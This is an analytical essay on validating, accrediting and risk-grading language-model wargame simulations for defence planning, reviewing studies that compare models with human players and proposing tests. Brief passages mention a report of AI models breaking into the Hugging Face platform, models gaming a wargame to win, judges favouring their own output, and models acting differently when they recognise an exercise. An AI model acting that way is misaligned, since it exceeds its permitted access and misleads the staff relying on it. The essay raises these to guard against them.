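The instruction divides the authority to decide whether a simulation is accurate. Each armed service has final authority over representations of its own forces. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries for the Pentagon, is the "final validation authority for representations of non-U.S. forces and capabilities". A table of Chinese missile ranges clearly falls under the DIA's authority, but it is less clear whether a prompt telling a language model to act as a foreign president does.

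The glossary supports a broad reading. It defines a representation as a model of "an entity or phenomenon" and its effects, and a model can be any physical, mathematical "or otherwise logical representation". A foreign leader is an entity, and a language model with a persona is arguably a logical representation of one. In practice, the persona also helps determine what the foreign forces can do, because a missile brigade is effectively absent from the game if the simulated leader never orders it to fire.

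On the narrow reading, "forces and capabilities" covers units, weapons and what they can do, but not a leader's intentions. The instruction does not mention leaders, personas or prompts. It also gives the DIA authority over simulations of US intelligence "processes and capabilities", which suggests that its drafters deliberately left out "processes" when they wrote about foreign states. DOT&E, writing under the 2009 edition, described the DIA's role as validating how a model represents a "non-US forces or threat weapon".

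The narrow reading fits the words better, but under it an outside agency would check the missile table while the organisation running the game could approve its own version of the enemy leader. This gap matters because small changes to the personas made war far more common in Snow Globe.

A persona can also mix the two kinds of content. It might include the line "your navy can hold the strait for a month", which is a statement about a capability and should go to the DIA on either reading. Even if the agency approved every word of a persona, it would still need to watch the simulated leader play, because the leader's behaviour also depends on the model.

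A safety case should therefore record which reading the organisation has adopted and who validated the persona. Asking the DIA is a reasonable first step, since the instruction requires it to be responsive to requests about foreign forces. Even with the agency's approval, a separate accreditation authority decides whether anyone may use the game.

### Influence and consequence

The instruction lacks a way to grade the risk of relying on a simulation, but engineers outside defence have developed one. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices. It grades the risk by how much the model influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be.

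NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grades the same two factors. NASA first wrote the standard partly in response to the investigation into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had used a tool calibrated on much smaller debris to estimate the damage from a piece of foam. NASA's later handbook (2026) places the statement of intended use directly before the grading and adds guidance on AI models.

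FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) has the clearest definitions of model influence and decision consequence. This guidance from the US drug regulator was still a draft in February 2026, according to Davies (2026) in *The FDA*. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence on the same question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm from a wrong decision, based on how severe and how probable that harm is. Assessors rate the two factors independently, and they rate the consequence as if they did not know how anyone would use the model.

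The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug trial uses a model to identify patients who are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after their dose. Nothing else informs the decision, so the model's influence is high. A mistake could kill someone, so the consequence is also high, and the overall risk is high. In the second, a manufacturer uses a model to check from images whether vials contain the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

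The guidance shows risk rising with either factor but gives no formula. A simple rule that agrees with both examples is to score each factor 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high, then add the scores. A total of 2 or 3 is low risk, 4 is medium, and 5 or 6 is high. The drug trial scores 3 + 3 = 6 and the factory 1 + 3 = 4. The scores only rank uses, so a 6 does not mean twice the danger of a 3.

NASA also uses its grading to decide whether a model must meet its standard. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the software company Validas, the grading sorts models into red, yellow and green. The standard is mandatory for red models and optional for yellow ones.

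Both factors need some care when applied to wargames. For consequence, the definition of harm has to be wide enough to cover bad advice. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, defines harm to include damage to "mission outcomes" as well as injury and damage to property. Under that definition, a failed landing counts as harm regardless of casualties.

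A simulation's influence on a decision is easy to underestimate, because few commanders would admit that a language model determined their choice. Staff can test this influence by asking whether the commander would have chosen the other plan if the simulation had favoured it. If so, the influence is high, however many other documents the commander considered.

Extra evidence lowers influence only if it is independent. The drug manufacturer measures the volume of the vials directly. An officer who spends a minute reading a ruling mostly learns whether it looks plausible, and a second language model trained on similar text may make the same mistake. A physics-based simulation of the same missile exchange would be a much better check.

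A deeper problem with borrowing this method is that V&V 40 implicitly relies on engineers being able to validate a model against well-controlled laboratory tests, as Pathmanathan (2024) points out in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*. Developers can respond to a high harm grade for a heart-valve model by testing it in the laboratory, but no comparable tests exist for a simulated president. The grading still works as a warning, but sometimes the only available responses will be to reduce the simulation's influence or to leave it out of the decision.

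### A scale of uses

The table applies the scoring rule to six uses of a language-model simulation. The grades are judgements about a typical case, and an organisation could reasonably change some of them.

| Use | Decision it informs | Influence | Consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | What students learn from an exercise | Medium (2) | Low (1) | 3, low |
| Suggesting hypotheses | What to study next | Medium (2) | Low (1) | 3, low |
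| Finding gaps in a plan | Whether to change the plan | Low (1) | High (3) | 4, medium |
| Comparing courses of action | Which plan to adopt | Medium (2) | High (3) | 5, high |
| Supporting doctrine | How forces will train and fight for years | Medium (2) | High (3) | 5, high |
| Advising in a live crisis | What to do in the next few hours | High (3) | High (3) | 6, high |

In teaching, the model shapes much of what students experience, but an instructor can correct its errors in the debrief and no operation depends on the result. The harm grade would rise if every class for ten years learned the same wrong lesson about an adversary. When the model is used to suggest hypotheses, a bad suggestion mostly wastes the time of whoever investigates it.

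Finding gaps and comparing courses of action can concern the same war plan and so have the same consequence, but the model has more influence on the comparison. If it suggests that a plan has no fuel for the return journey, the staff can check the plan, and the model's opinion then hardly matters. They have no comparable way to check its ranking of Plan A above Plan B.

The low influence score for finding gaps applies only to gaps that the model reports. If the model reports none and the staff concludes that there are none, the staff is relying on the model for something it has not checked itself. Influence is then high, and the total rises to 6. An intended-use statement should explicitly rule out treating the absence of reported gaps as clearance.

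Doctrine passes through many reviews before anyone acts on it, which limits a simulation's influence, but an error can spread to every unit in the force. In a live crisis there may be no time to collect other evidence, so a simulation meant to be one source among several can easily become the main one.

The scale also stops at 3 for consequence, so losing a ship and starting a nuclear war get the same score. An organisation that might use simulations in a nuclear crisis should add a fourth level and rate any such use as at least high risk, however much evidence supports it.

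### When the use changes

Each grade applies to one use of a simulation, and people can change the use without changing the software. An analyst might run an exploratory game to generate hypotheses, and someone else might then present the share of runs that ended in war as a forecast in a briefing. This could happen with the Snow Globe figures. If a commander weighs the forecast alongside staff estimates when choosing between plans, the total rises from 3 to 5. If the forecast is the only evidence on the question, the total is 6.

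STARCOM requires a new risk assessment or a new accreditation for any use outside the approved scope, but the rule works only if somebody notices the new use. The analyst knows the scope but may not be at the briefing, and the person who copied the number may never have seen the scope. It would help to print the intended use next to every figure and to make whoever moves a result into a new document responsible for checking that the new use is allowed.

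Reusing a training tool for planning moves the use from 3 to 5. This reuse is harder to resist because the tool already works and people like it. An instructor may want an aggressive Red that gives students plenty to react to. In planning, the same aggression is a defeater because it could lead a staff to prepare for the wrong war.

DOT&E expects a fresh accreditation for each new use, but allows a team to reuse earlier work and concentrate on what has changed. For a wargame, the verification (for example, that fuel runs out when it should) should carry over fairly well, but the validation of Red mostly will not. When results from a low-fidelity model drive decisions, STARCOM also suggests running a high-fidelity model afterwards to see whether it agrees. Planners could do this for missile losses, but not for a foreign leader's decisions, because no high-fidelity model of a foreign leader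 exists.

The most difficult example is an informal exercise that would not usually be called a wargame. A staff officer asks a commercial chatbot to play the adversary's defence minister and tries out several responses to a blockade. The next morning, a staff paper includes the sentence "Red is likely to back down". The officer never stated a purpose, chose a scenario or recorded which model the chatbot used.

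Instruction 5000.61 plausibly covers the exercise, since it applies to simulations the department uses as well as those it builds, and it defines a simulation broadly, as a method for implementing a model over time. But no official could accredit the exercise, because accreditation requires a specific purpose and the exercise had none. Its small size is not an excuse either. An earlier edition of NASA's handbook applied the standard to modelling efforts of any size if their influence and the consequence of the decision warranted it.

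The consequence grade for the officer's conversation is high because it bears on the blockade decision. Its influence is unknown but could also be high, because a reader of the staff paper cannot tell that the sentence came from a chatbot. Banning such conversations would probably just make officers stop mentioning them. A more workable policy would treat any undeclared use only as a way to suggest hypotheses. Officers could then think aloud with a chatbot freely, but would have to declare the source and the new use before putting its answer in a staff paper.

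### Whether accreditation is too slow

Many people who run exploratory games will object that they cannot wait for an accreditation, because these games are meant to test ideas quickly and discard the bad ones. Writing four formal documents could take longer than setting up and playing the game. New models make the problem worse, because a major version change cancels the existing accreditation under STARCOM's rules, and commercial developers release new versions every few months. Kapusta and colleagues list uncertainty about testing and assurance among the reasons for the slow adoption of AI in defence.

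The objection is right about the strictest rules, but those apply to simulations that help decide whether a weapon or other system works, not to wargames for planning. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids accreditation until verification and validation are complete for the intended evaluation. Testers have to decide at the start how much uncertainty is acceptable, then measure it with data from live tests. A game about a future war has no live tests, so it would never begin if these rules applied to it.

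Instruction 5000.61 is much looser. DoD describes the process as "flexible, tailorable, and adaptable", and the MIL-STD-3022 templates are only recommended. For a game that only suggests hypotheses, the minimum record could probably fit on two pages, most of them copied from the previous game. An office might not need a new accreditation each time, because intended use is defined in terms of a class of problems. One approval could plausibly cover hypothesis games on many scenarios, provided they use the same software version and produce only lists of questions.

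Kapusta and colleagues also argue that assurance can speed adoption, because developers lose time when they do not know what evidence an approver will want. They offer this as a reason for their framework but do not report a trial that measured the time saved. The argument is still reasonable for wargames, because a team that knows its game scores 3 can stop gathering evidence much earlier than a team that has to guess.

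Tailoring carries the risk that a busy team will reduce the work to nothing. The instruction specifies what the record must contain but not how thorough the checks behind it must be, and the people who decide that are often in a hurry. Someone outside the team should therefore set the harm grade before the first run. The team could then get quick approval for an exploratory game, but it could not get the same approval for a choice between two real war plans by calling that exploratory too.

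## Whether the simulated adversary resembles the real one

A simulation's safety case has to show that the adversary model resembles the real adversary closely enough for the simulation's stated purpose. The adversary model consists of the language model that plays the opposing side, its prompt and persona, and any source material it receives. Some critics think no such model could stand in for a foreign leadership, however carefully staff build it.

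### The category-error objection

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, give the fullest version of the objection. They think it is a "category error" to treat a game played entirely by language models as a wargame. For them, a wargame is a way of studying how people think when information is short and the stakes are high, and much of its value comes from the debrief, where players explain why they acted as they did. Their argument has roughly four premises:

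1. A wargame produces evidence about whoever makes the decisions in it.
2. In a game between language models, the models make all the decisions.
3. People will make the decisions in a real war.
4. Evidence about how models decide is not evidence about how people decide.

Conclusion: a game between models gives a planner little evidence about a real war.

The objection depends mostly on the claim that evidence about models is not evidence about people. Forecasters rely on computer models of the weather because they have compared the models' forecasts with the actual weather many thousands of times. Evidence about a language model could likewise become evidence about a foreign leader if somebody showed that the two behave alike. The objection therefore holds against any untested adversary model, but it does not prove that testing would be useless. Panda and Reddie seem to allow that testing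 could help, since they ask wargamers for a more disciplined approach to validating games that use AI.

Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix game the way a professional does. In a matrix game, players argue for what their actions should achieve. A model has no personal grudges and no lifetime of playing games. It also draws on far more information than any official could, and it is unclear how to make it forget things the way people do.

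A player's grudge against the person running the game is irrelevant to what Moscow or Beijing would do, so a simulation may be better without it. The difference in memory is harder to dismiss. A real defence minister works from a few briefings and some half-remembered history. A model that has read far more may choose options that would never occur to the minister and avoid mistakes the minister would make.

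In their War on the Rocks article, League and Dawson agree that games played only by models are much more informative about models than about how people would fight. But they dispute the assumption that only people will make the decisions, and they want to define a wargame as a way to study decision-makers of any kind.

This reply works for some questions, such as how a staff's own officers will use a model's advice in a crisis. The game has to include the model because its behaviour is part of what the staff is studying. Learning about an adversary's AI-assisted staff is much harder. The game would need the model the adversary uses, the instructions given to it, and people who accept or ignore its answers as the adversary's officers would, none of which an American commercial model with a short persona provides.

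### What the objection rules out

Without separate evidence that the simulated Red resembles a human enemy, the objection rules out every use that treats Red's decisions as a forecast of that enemy's. A staff could not take the share of runs that end in war as the probability of war, prefer Plan A because Red backed down when facing it, or use the model in a live crisis to judge whether the other side is bluffing.

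The objection matters much less where the staff can check a result without trusting Red. Suppose the simulated enemy attacks a fuel depot that the plan leaves undefended. If a real enemy could reach the depot, the plan has a weakness, whether or not that enemy's current leaders would choose to attack there. The simulation can therefore still be used to find gaps, suggest hypotheses and do most kinds of teaching. A run in which Red finds no weakness still does not show that the plan is sound.

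Panda and Reddie accept many supporting uses for models, including writing scenarios and injects, preparing answers to questions that players are likely to ask, and looking for patterns in hundreds of pages of debrief notes. They would also let a model help human Red players think through an adversary's likely responses. I am more cautious about this last use, because a tired player may adopt whatever the model suggests, which would in effect leave the model playing Red.

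### Five kinds of validity

"Resembles the real adversary" could mean several things, and each calls for different evidence.

| Kind of validity | What it would show | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible to experts | Specialists find the play believable | Specialists read the moves and comment |
| Matches human players | The model chooses as people do in the same game | People and the model get the same briefing and options |
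| Matches past behaviour | The model does what the adversary did | Replay a past crisis |
| Predicts new behaviour | The model anticipates what the adversary does next | Record forecasts before the events |
| Changes correctly with traits | Play shifts as it should when the leader or the leader's situation is different | Change one trait and compare the result with expectations written down beforehand |

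Expert judgments of plausibility are the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. Developers train language models on so much human writing that a model can produce a convincing Russian communiqué even if Russia would never send it. Experts who read the communiqué mostly judge the writing and whether it fits what they already believe.

A planner also needs more than a believable pattern. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow an example from the philosophy of science: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers correctly, but most people do not multiply that way. The sticks are enough for finding a product, but not for learning which mistakes a tired person will make. Planners usually have questions of the second kind, such as what the adversary would do if NATO did something for the first time. Zhao and colleagues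 argue that a simulation that merely reproduces a pattern cannot be used to answer such questions, because it might produce the pattern for the wrong reasons.

Researchers often rely on subjective validation, which is weak evidence. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers that used language models to simulate people interacting, mostly on social media or in invented communities. In 22 of them, the main validation was entirely subjective, and 15 had no other kind. These subjective checks included judgements of believability by researchers, paid online workers or another language model, as well as loose comparisons with well-known social patterns. Larooij and Törnberg point out that such tests are easy to pass. People are poor at spotting AI-written text, especially when they see it without human-written text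 to compare it with.

One of the 35 in the review, WarAgent, simulated countries going to war, though the review was not about wargames. Its developers asked experts whether each country's actions suited its profile and compared the simulated alliances and declarations of war with the historical ones. That is better than checking believability alone. Wargamers have no obvious reason to validate their simulations more rigorously than the rest of the field does, and they have less data for doing so.

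### Fifteen attachés against a simulated Russia

An Arctic wargame at George Mason University in November 2025 shows what expert judgement can and can't establish. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

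The prompt in Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) gave each Russian institution a weight, with the Putin regime's the largest, and adjusted the weights as the game went on. If NATO used force, for example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. The prompt also included an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to produce one national decision, usually a package of several actions. A gamemaster checked the decision only for obvious errors.

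The attachés found much of the play familiar. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude, staged media footage of Norwegian "aggression", and began deniable underwater operations. Together, these moves split the allies between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. Wolfe concludes that the model created the kind of specific dilemma that a human Red team would.

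The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia also thought the simulated Russia was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, never had its president contact another leader directly, and never reacted out of proportion. One specialist said that "logical" and "measured" do not always describe the Kremlin. Others said the simulation lacked the repeated games of chicken, the sensitivity to humiliation, and the muddle and corruption that hamper real Russian operations. The model also made factual mistakes. It based a "scientific safety zone" on a maritime convention that provides for no such zones, and it offered Poland better terms on gas shipments that Russia does not send there.

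Wolfe attributes the caution to the escalation penalty, which rewarded restraint, and to the tendency of models to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers. The prompt may also have contributed, because it described Putin's authority but not his temperament. A single game cannot separate these causes, so a staff might draw the wrong lesson from it. If the penalty was responsible, the staff could mistake the designers' own assumption for Russian behaviour.

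Wolfe recommends adding triggers for humiliation, a profile of the leader, and larger swings in risk appetite. These changes would probably make the next simulated Russia more convincing to the same specialists. But it would convince them because it followed their own account of Russia, so their approval would not be evidence that the account was accurate. The specialists may well be right, but expert judgement was the only test in this exercise, and Wolfe acknowledges that validating the accuracy of such behaviour is "inherently difficult".

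A safety case could fairly cite this game as evidence that the model can sustain pressure across several domains in ways that NATO officers recognise. That is enough for teaching, or for finding issues on which allies might disagree. The game would not support a claim that Russia would stay below the threshold of war in such a crisis, because the specialists thought the model was wrong on that point.

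### Comparing models with human players

A stronger test gives people and models the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) organised 214 national security experts into 48 teams that advised the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese maritime militia near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now far out of date, each simulated six-person teams playing the same two moves, with 80 games per set-up.

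GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 is the weakest of the three models, so the fact that it matched the experts on the most actions is a reason to doubt the measure. "About as often" means that Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, which is weaker than finding agreement. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, if half the human teams chose an action, the simulated teams' rate could differ by up to about 18 percentage points and the gap would still not be significant. GPT-3.5 was also the only one of the three whose choices changed with how well the weapon's crew had been trained, which made no detectable difference to the experts' choices.

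Other results were worse for the models. Human teams that began with de-escalation turned aggressive in the second move 65 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed with one another, even when strongly prompted to, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony".

In the most damaging test, the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, then as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in what the teams did. An adversary model that behaves the same way no matter who is supposed to be in charge is useless for studying a particular leader, even if its average choices look human.

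In Snow Globe, by contrast, the leaders' personas had a large effect. The two set-ups differed in many ways, so it is unclear why personas had a large effect in only one. One likely reason is that Snow Globe's personas were close to orders, whereas Lamparth's teams had a character description alongside a detailed briefing and the president's priorities. A staff can't assume that a result from one set-up will hold in its own.

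This experiment is also limited as evidence about an adversary, because the experts were playing the American side and the sample leaned towards an American outlook. Even a perfect match between the simulation and the experts would have validated only the simulated American side.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and did include adversaries. It used four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire, that graduate students at US universities had already played. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and, in each round, picked one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. Six models then chose from the same menus, and the researchers counted how often they picked the same option as the students.

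| Model | Agreement in round one | Agreement in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

With three to six options, someone choosing at random would agree with the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. The best models clearly beat that in the first round, but in the second round all six models were in or near that range.

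Solopova and colleagues conclude that models diverge from people as a crisis becomes more complicated. That may be true, but two features of the experiment could produce the same drop in agreement. The students saw and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while the prompt asked the models for both rounds in a single answer, so the models planned their second move without those results. The wildfire scenario, on which models and students agreed most, also had no second round, so its absence alone would have lowered the second-round average.

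The first-round figures are also hard to interpret, because the study compares each model's choice with one human choice, and nobody knows how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. If they would have agreed 55 percent of the time, Gemini did about as well as anyone could, but if the rate is 90 percent, it did badly. Most of the students had also presumably never worked in the governments they were playing.

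Two details should worry wargamers more than the averages. Agreement was lowest in the Arctic simulation, and Solopova and colleagues suggest that models resemble people more in cooperative emergencies than in contests between rivals. The models' explanations for their choices also focused mainly on stability and cooperation, whichever actor they were playing, with little openly adversarial reasoning. A model that plays Russia this way might still pick the right option from a fixed list, but it would be a poor guide to what Russia would do without one.

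### The Greenland games and recorded crises

Real crises might be a better point of comparison than students. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American pressure to acquire Greenland. Each game lasted five rounds, and each player chose from eight actions, such as making an offer, posturing militarily or appealing to an institution. Adl and Williams used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to its own gain, reciprocity, equality, norms and keeping its word.

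Adl and Williams had no people play the game, and they list the lack of a human baseline among their limitations. They instead compare the models with datasets of past crises and with other foreign-policy tests. Past crises are a loose test here. They can show whether states often escalate in disputes over territory, but not what Denmark should do in round three after an American offer and a Russian threat, because there has been only one Greenland dispute and it did not follow the game's rules.

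Loose comparisons are also easy to satisfy. Adl and Williams note that the simulated Denmark's strong regard for norms is consistent with the real Denmark's commitment of 42 billion kroner to Arctic defence, though they call the parallel illustrative. A Denmark that cared only about its own security might have committed the same amount, so a staff cannot use the commitment to choose between the two adversary models.

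In some games, Russia's instructions made it a spoiler that benefits from division. The theory predicted more escalation, but escalatory actions fell from 22.2 to 16.1 percent of all decisions. Adl and Williams suggest that a visible spoiler encouraged the other players to show restraint. Without a baseline of people playing the same game, there is no way to tell whether this is a real insight into alliances or a quirk of the models.

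A more basic problem is that many of the study's games may not have used a language model. Adl and Williams checked the 3,615 archived games and classed only 2,185 as real calls to a language model. Another 1,160 have the signature of a mock program that stood in for the models, and 270 are uncertain. For this reason, Adl and Williams restrict their main tests to the English-language games. But the number of decisions in those tests matches the total for all 2,572 English games, so the tests apparently include 317 games that they classed as mock.

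This affects the study's finding that the United States sometimes acquires Greenland peacefully, but only when certain models play the American side. Of the 58 games that ended this way, 49 were in Danish or Chinese, and the checks class none of the games in those languages as real. A planner who drew conclusions about diplomacy from this finding could be relying on placeholder output.

### Why better evidence is hard to get

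When a simulation is tested by replaying history, the model may get the right answer from its training data. For example, a staff could give a model the information that Soviet leaders had in October 1962 and see whether it withdraws the missiles from Cuba, but its training data certainly includes how that crisis ended. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a simulation's designers may think historical events are emerging from the agents' decisions when the model is reproducing them from its training texts.

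Changing the countries' names only partly disguises a historical conflict, because a model can easily recognise a superpower, an island and a naval blockade. The WarAgent study tested hiding the countries' identities, then revealing them, and also supplying false facts. If revealing the names changes the outcome, the model is probably drawing on what it remembers about the war. If the outcome stays the same, the model may have ignored the names or recognised the war from the start.

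Simulations of leaders now in power have too little data to draw on. States exaggerate their resolve in public because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats. Panda and Reddie point out that officials express their doubts in private discussions, most of which never reach a training set. A model trained on speeches and doctrine may therefore portray leaders as more resolute than they are. Expert-written personas can correct for this only as far as the experts know what officials say in private. Larooij and Törnberg think that properly validating a simulated individual would require surveys, experiments or personal data from that individual, and no foreign president is going to provide these.

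Developers also train models to be helpful and avoid harm, which can change how the models play an enemy. Researchers disagree about the direction of this change. Solopova and colleagues found a strong preference for cooperative explanations, while Panda and Reddie think it reasonable to suspect that training on human feedback contributes to nuclear escalation in some simulations. A staff can correct for the bias only if it knows the bias's direction in its own game.

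A model may also recognise that a crisis is invented and treat it as a story or a puzzle. Lamparth and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the simulated players were only role-playing as military decision-makers, and the results did not change. This is slightly reassuring, but both models are old, and the instruction described the characters, not the model's own situation. Cohen is less reassured and cites OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that models can misunderstand the purpose of a task. A model that treats a wargame as a problem to beat could find a winning move that no government would consider.

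Human players know they are in a game as well. League and Dawson observe that games push players towards action more than reality does, and that players' backgrounds and even their state on the day affect the result. Most of the people available to play Red are Western officers and academics. If a model matched them perfectly, the staff would have shown that the model could replace their usual Red team, which may save a lot of money, but not that either the model or the team resembles the Russian leadership.

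### A test programme that a staff could run

These obstacles rule out anything like proof, but a staff can still get much better evidence than a panel's approval. Four kinds of test seem feasible with ordinary resources, and the staff could do more of them as the harm grade rises.

**Matched human games.** Adl and Williams recommend having policy students or experts play the same game as the models, with the same roles and actions. The staff should use several human teams, and everyone should receive the same news between rounds. Let *M* be how often the model agrees with a human team, *H* how often two human teams agree with each other, and *C* the agreement expected by chance. The model's share of the achievable agreement is then

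(*M* − *C*) / (*H* − *C*)

Gemini's first-round agreement was 54 percent, and this example assumes that chance agreement is 25 percent. If two groups of students would also agree 54 percent of the time, the score is 1, meaning that the model matches a group of students as well as another group would. If they would agree 90 percent of the time, the score is 0.45. For an adversary model, the best human players to compare it with would be people who have negotiated with the government in question or worked inside it.

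Staff can test the adversary model with sealed forecasts. Before a real event, such as the adversary's response to an announced naval exercise, they run the model many times, record how often it takes each action, and give these figures to someone outside the team to score afterwards. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the adversary took the action and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the adversary takes the action and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25.

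The adversary model should have to outperform several baselines, including a regional analyst and the rule that the adversary will do what it did last time. The staff must also freeze the model version and cut off its internet access so that it cannot retrieve reports of the event. This is the only one of the four tests that fully avoids the problem of remembered history. Its weakness is that nearly all the events will occur in peacetime, and a model that is excellent at predicting protest notes could still be hopeless at predicting missile launches.

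In a **trait swap**, the staff changes one thing about the simulated leader and checks whether the leader's play changes in the direction specialists predicted in advance. At a minimum, the play should change as predicted when a pacifist is replaced with a sociopath, and a model that fails this test should not play a named leader. Passing is weak evidence if the persona already describes how the leader would act, as Snow Globe's did. A harder test gives the model a fact about the leader, such as having taken power in a coup two months ago or lost a border war as a young officer, and leaves it to work out the consequences.

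Some swaps, such as changing the leader's favourite sport, should make no difference. If Red becomes more aggressive after one of these, the earlier successes start to look like luck. The staff can also test whether the model responds differently because the scenario is fictional, by running the same crisis with and without a label that says it is an exercise. A change in Red's behaviour would be a defeater for any claim about the real adversary. Finding no change would be weaker evidence, since the model may have treated the unlabelled crisis as an exercise too.

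**Rival adversary models.** Specialists disagree about most foreign leaderships, and a single persona hides the disagreement. A staff could instead ask specialists with opposing views to each build a simulated adversary, or Red. One simulated Russia might treat every crisis as a game of chicken, another might be a cautious bureaucracy like the one in the Arctic game, and a third might care mostly about the regime's survival. Each specialist would check that their Red reflects their view. Running each Red on more than one language model would help to separate the effects of the specialist's view from the effects of the language model.

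The staff then plays its plan against every version of Red. If the plan fails only against the Russia that plays chicken, the commander learns which belief about Russia the plan depends on, and intelligence officers know what to look into. This is useful even if nobody knows which Red is correct. Sealed forecasts might gradually provide evidence for one over the others, though probably not within the life of a single plan.

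Averaging the results would be a mistake. A plan that succeeds against two of three Reds does not have a 67 percent chance of success, because nobody has shown that the three views are equally likely or that the real leader holds any of them.

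## How moves are judged, and how to audit the rulings

Red's decisions affect a game only through the adjudicator's rulings. A staff could build a convincing simulated Russia, have it send armed ships to stop a boarding party, and still learn the wrong lesson if the adjudicator wrongly lets the boarding succeed. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the adjudicator rules consistently and that a reviewer can trace each ruling to its source. Both depend heavily on how much freedom the adjudicator has, which wargamers have argued about for two centuries.

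### Four ways to judge a move

The first Kriegsspiel used fixed rules and data to produce results, a method wargamers call rigid adjudication. Many officers credited wargaming with part of Prussia's success in the wars of 1866 and 1870. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) reports that as wargaming spread after those wars, methods that relied on the game director's judgement became more popular. In free adjudication, the umpire decides from professional experience. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire may change the result the rules supply.

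The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* (2013) still distinguishes rigid from free adjudication, comparing the first to chess and the second to judging an art show. Rigid rules leave less room for the umpire's bias but also less flexibility. The college often chooses free adjudication, since its games about campaigns and strategy depend on expert judgement.

A panel can replace a single umpire. For high-level policy games, the wargame designer Tom Mouat recommends that everyone estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates at once. In a group of fewer than about twenty, the median becomes the odds, so one extreme opinion has little effect. The organisers also record the spread, because disagreement among experts can be a finding in itself.

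Suppose Blue asks an ally to open its airfields. The four methods might handle the request like this:

| Method | Invented example of a ruling |
|---|---|
| Rigid | A table gives any such request to a treaty ally a 60 percent chance, and a die decides |
| Semi-rigid | The umpire starts from 60 percent, lowers it to 45 because the ally has an election next week, writes down why, and rolls the die |
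| Free | The umpire thinks about the ally's position and rules that it refuses |
| Panel | Five experts estimate 30, 40, 45, 60 and 80 percent, and a die decides at the median of 45 |

Many language-model adjudicators use free adjudication, whether or not their designers call it that. Snow Globe's adjudicator had no tables and was told only to combine the plans into a story. The staff college exercise was closer to semi-rigid adjudication, because its model had tables of missile kill probabilities and officers corrected its rulings.

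### The adjudicator as the dominant player

*Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013) argues that umpires are "dominant players", and that treating them as impartial is one of two main reasons why games about unfamiliar problems produce unreliable results. An umpire who decides what a move achieves also decides what situation everyone faces on the next turn, though players tend to think of umpires as neutral. If an umpire believes that blockades rarely work, Blue will soon stop trying them, and the final report may say that Blue's officers saw little value in blockades.

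The other reason is that designers treat the players' decisions as the game's main output, although the reasoning behind them is more useful. Both problems are worst for subjects such as a regional nuclear conflict, where nobody has enough experience or data to notice when the umpire is wrong. Downes-Martin wants analysts to study the umpires' behaviour the way they study the players'.

This advice matters more when the umpire is a language model, because the same model may judge every run. If it underrates blockades, they will fail too often across all the runs, and an analyst who sees only the totals could easily mistake this bias for a strong result.

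If the model that judges moves also plays Red, it will be ruling on its own moves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models grading text tend to favour their own writing, and that the preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising it. That research did not involve wargames, but a team can easily avoid the risk by using models from different developers to play Red and to judge moves.

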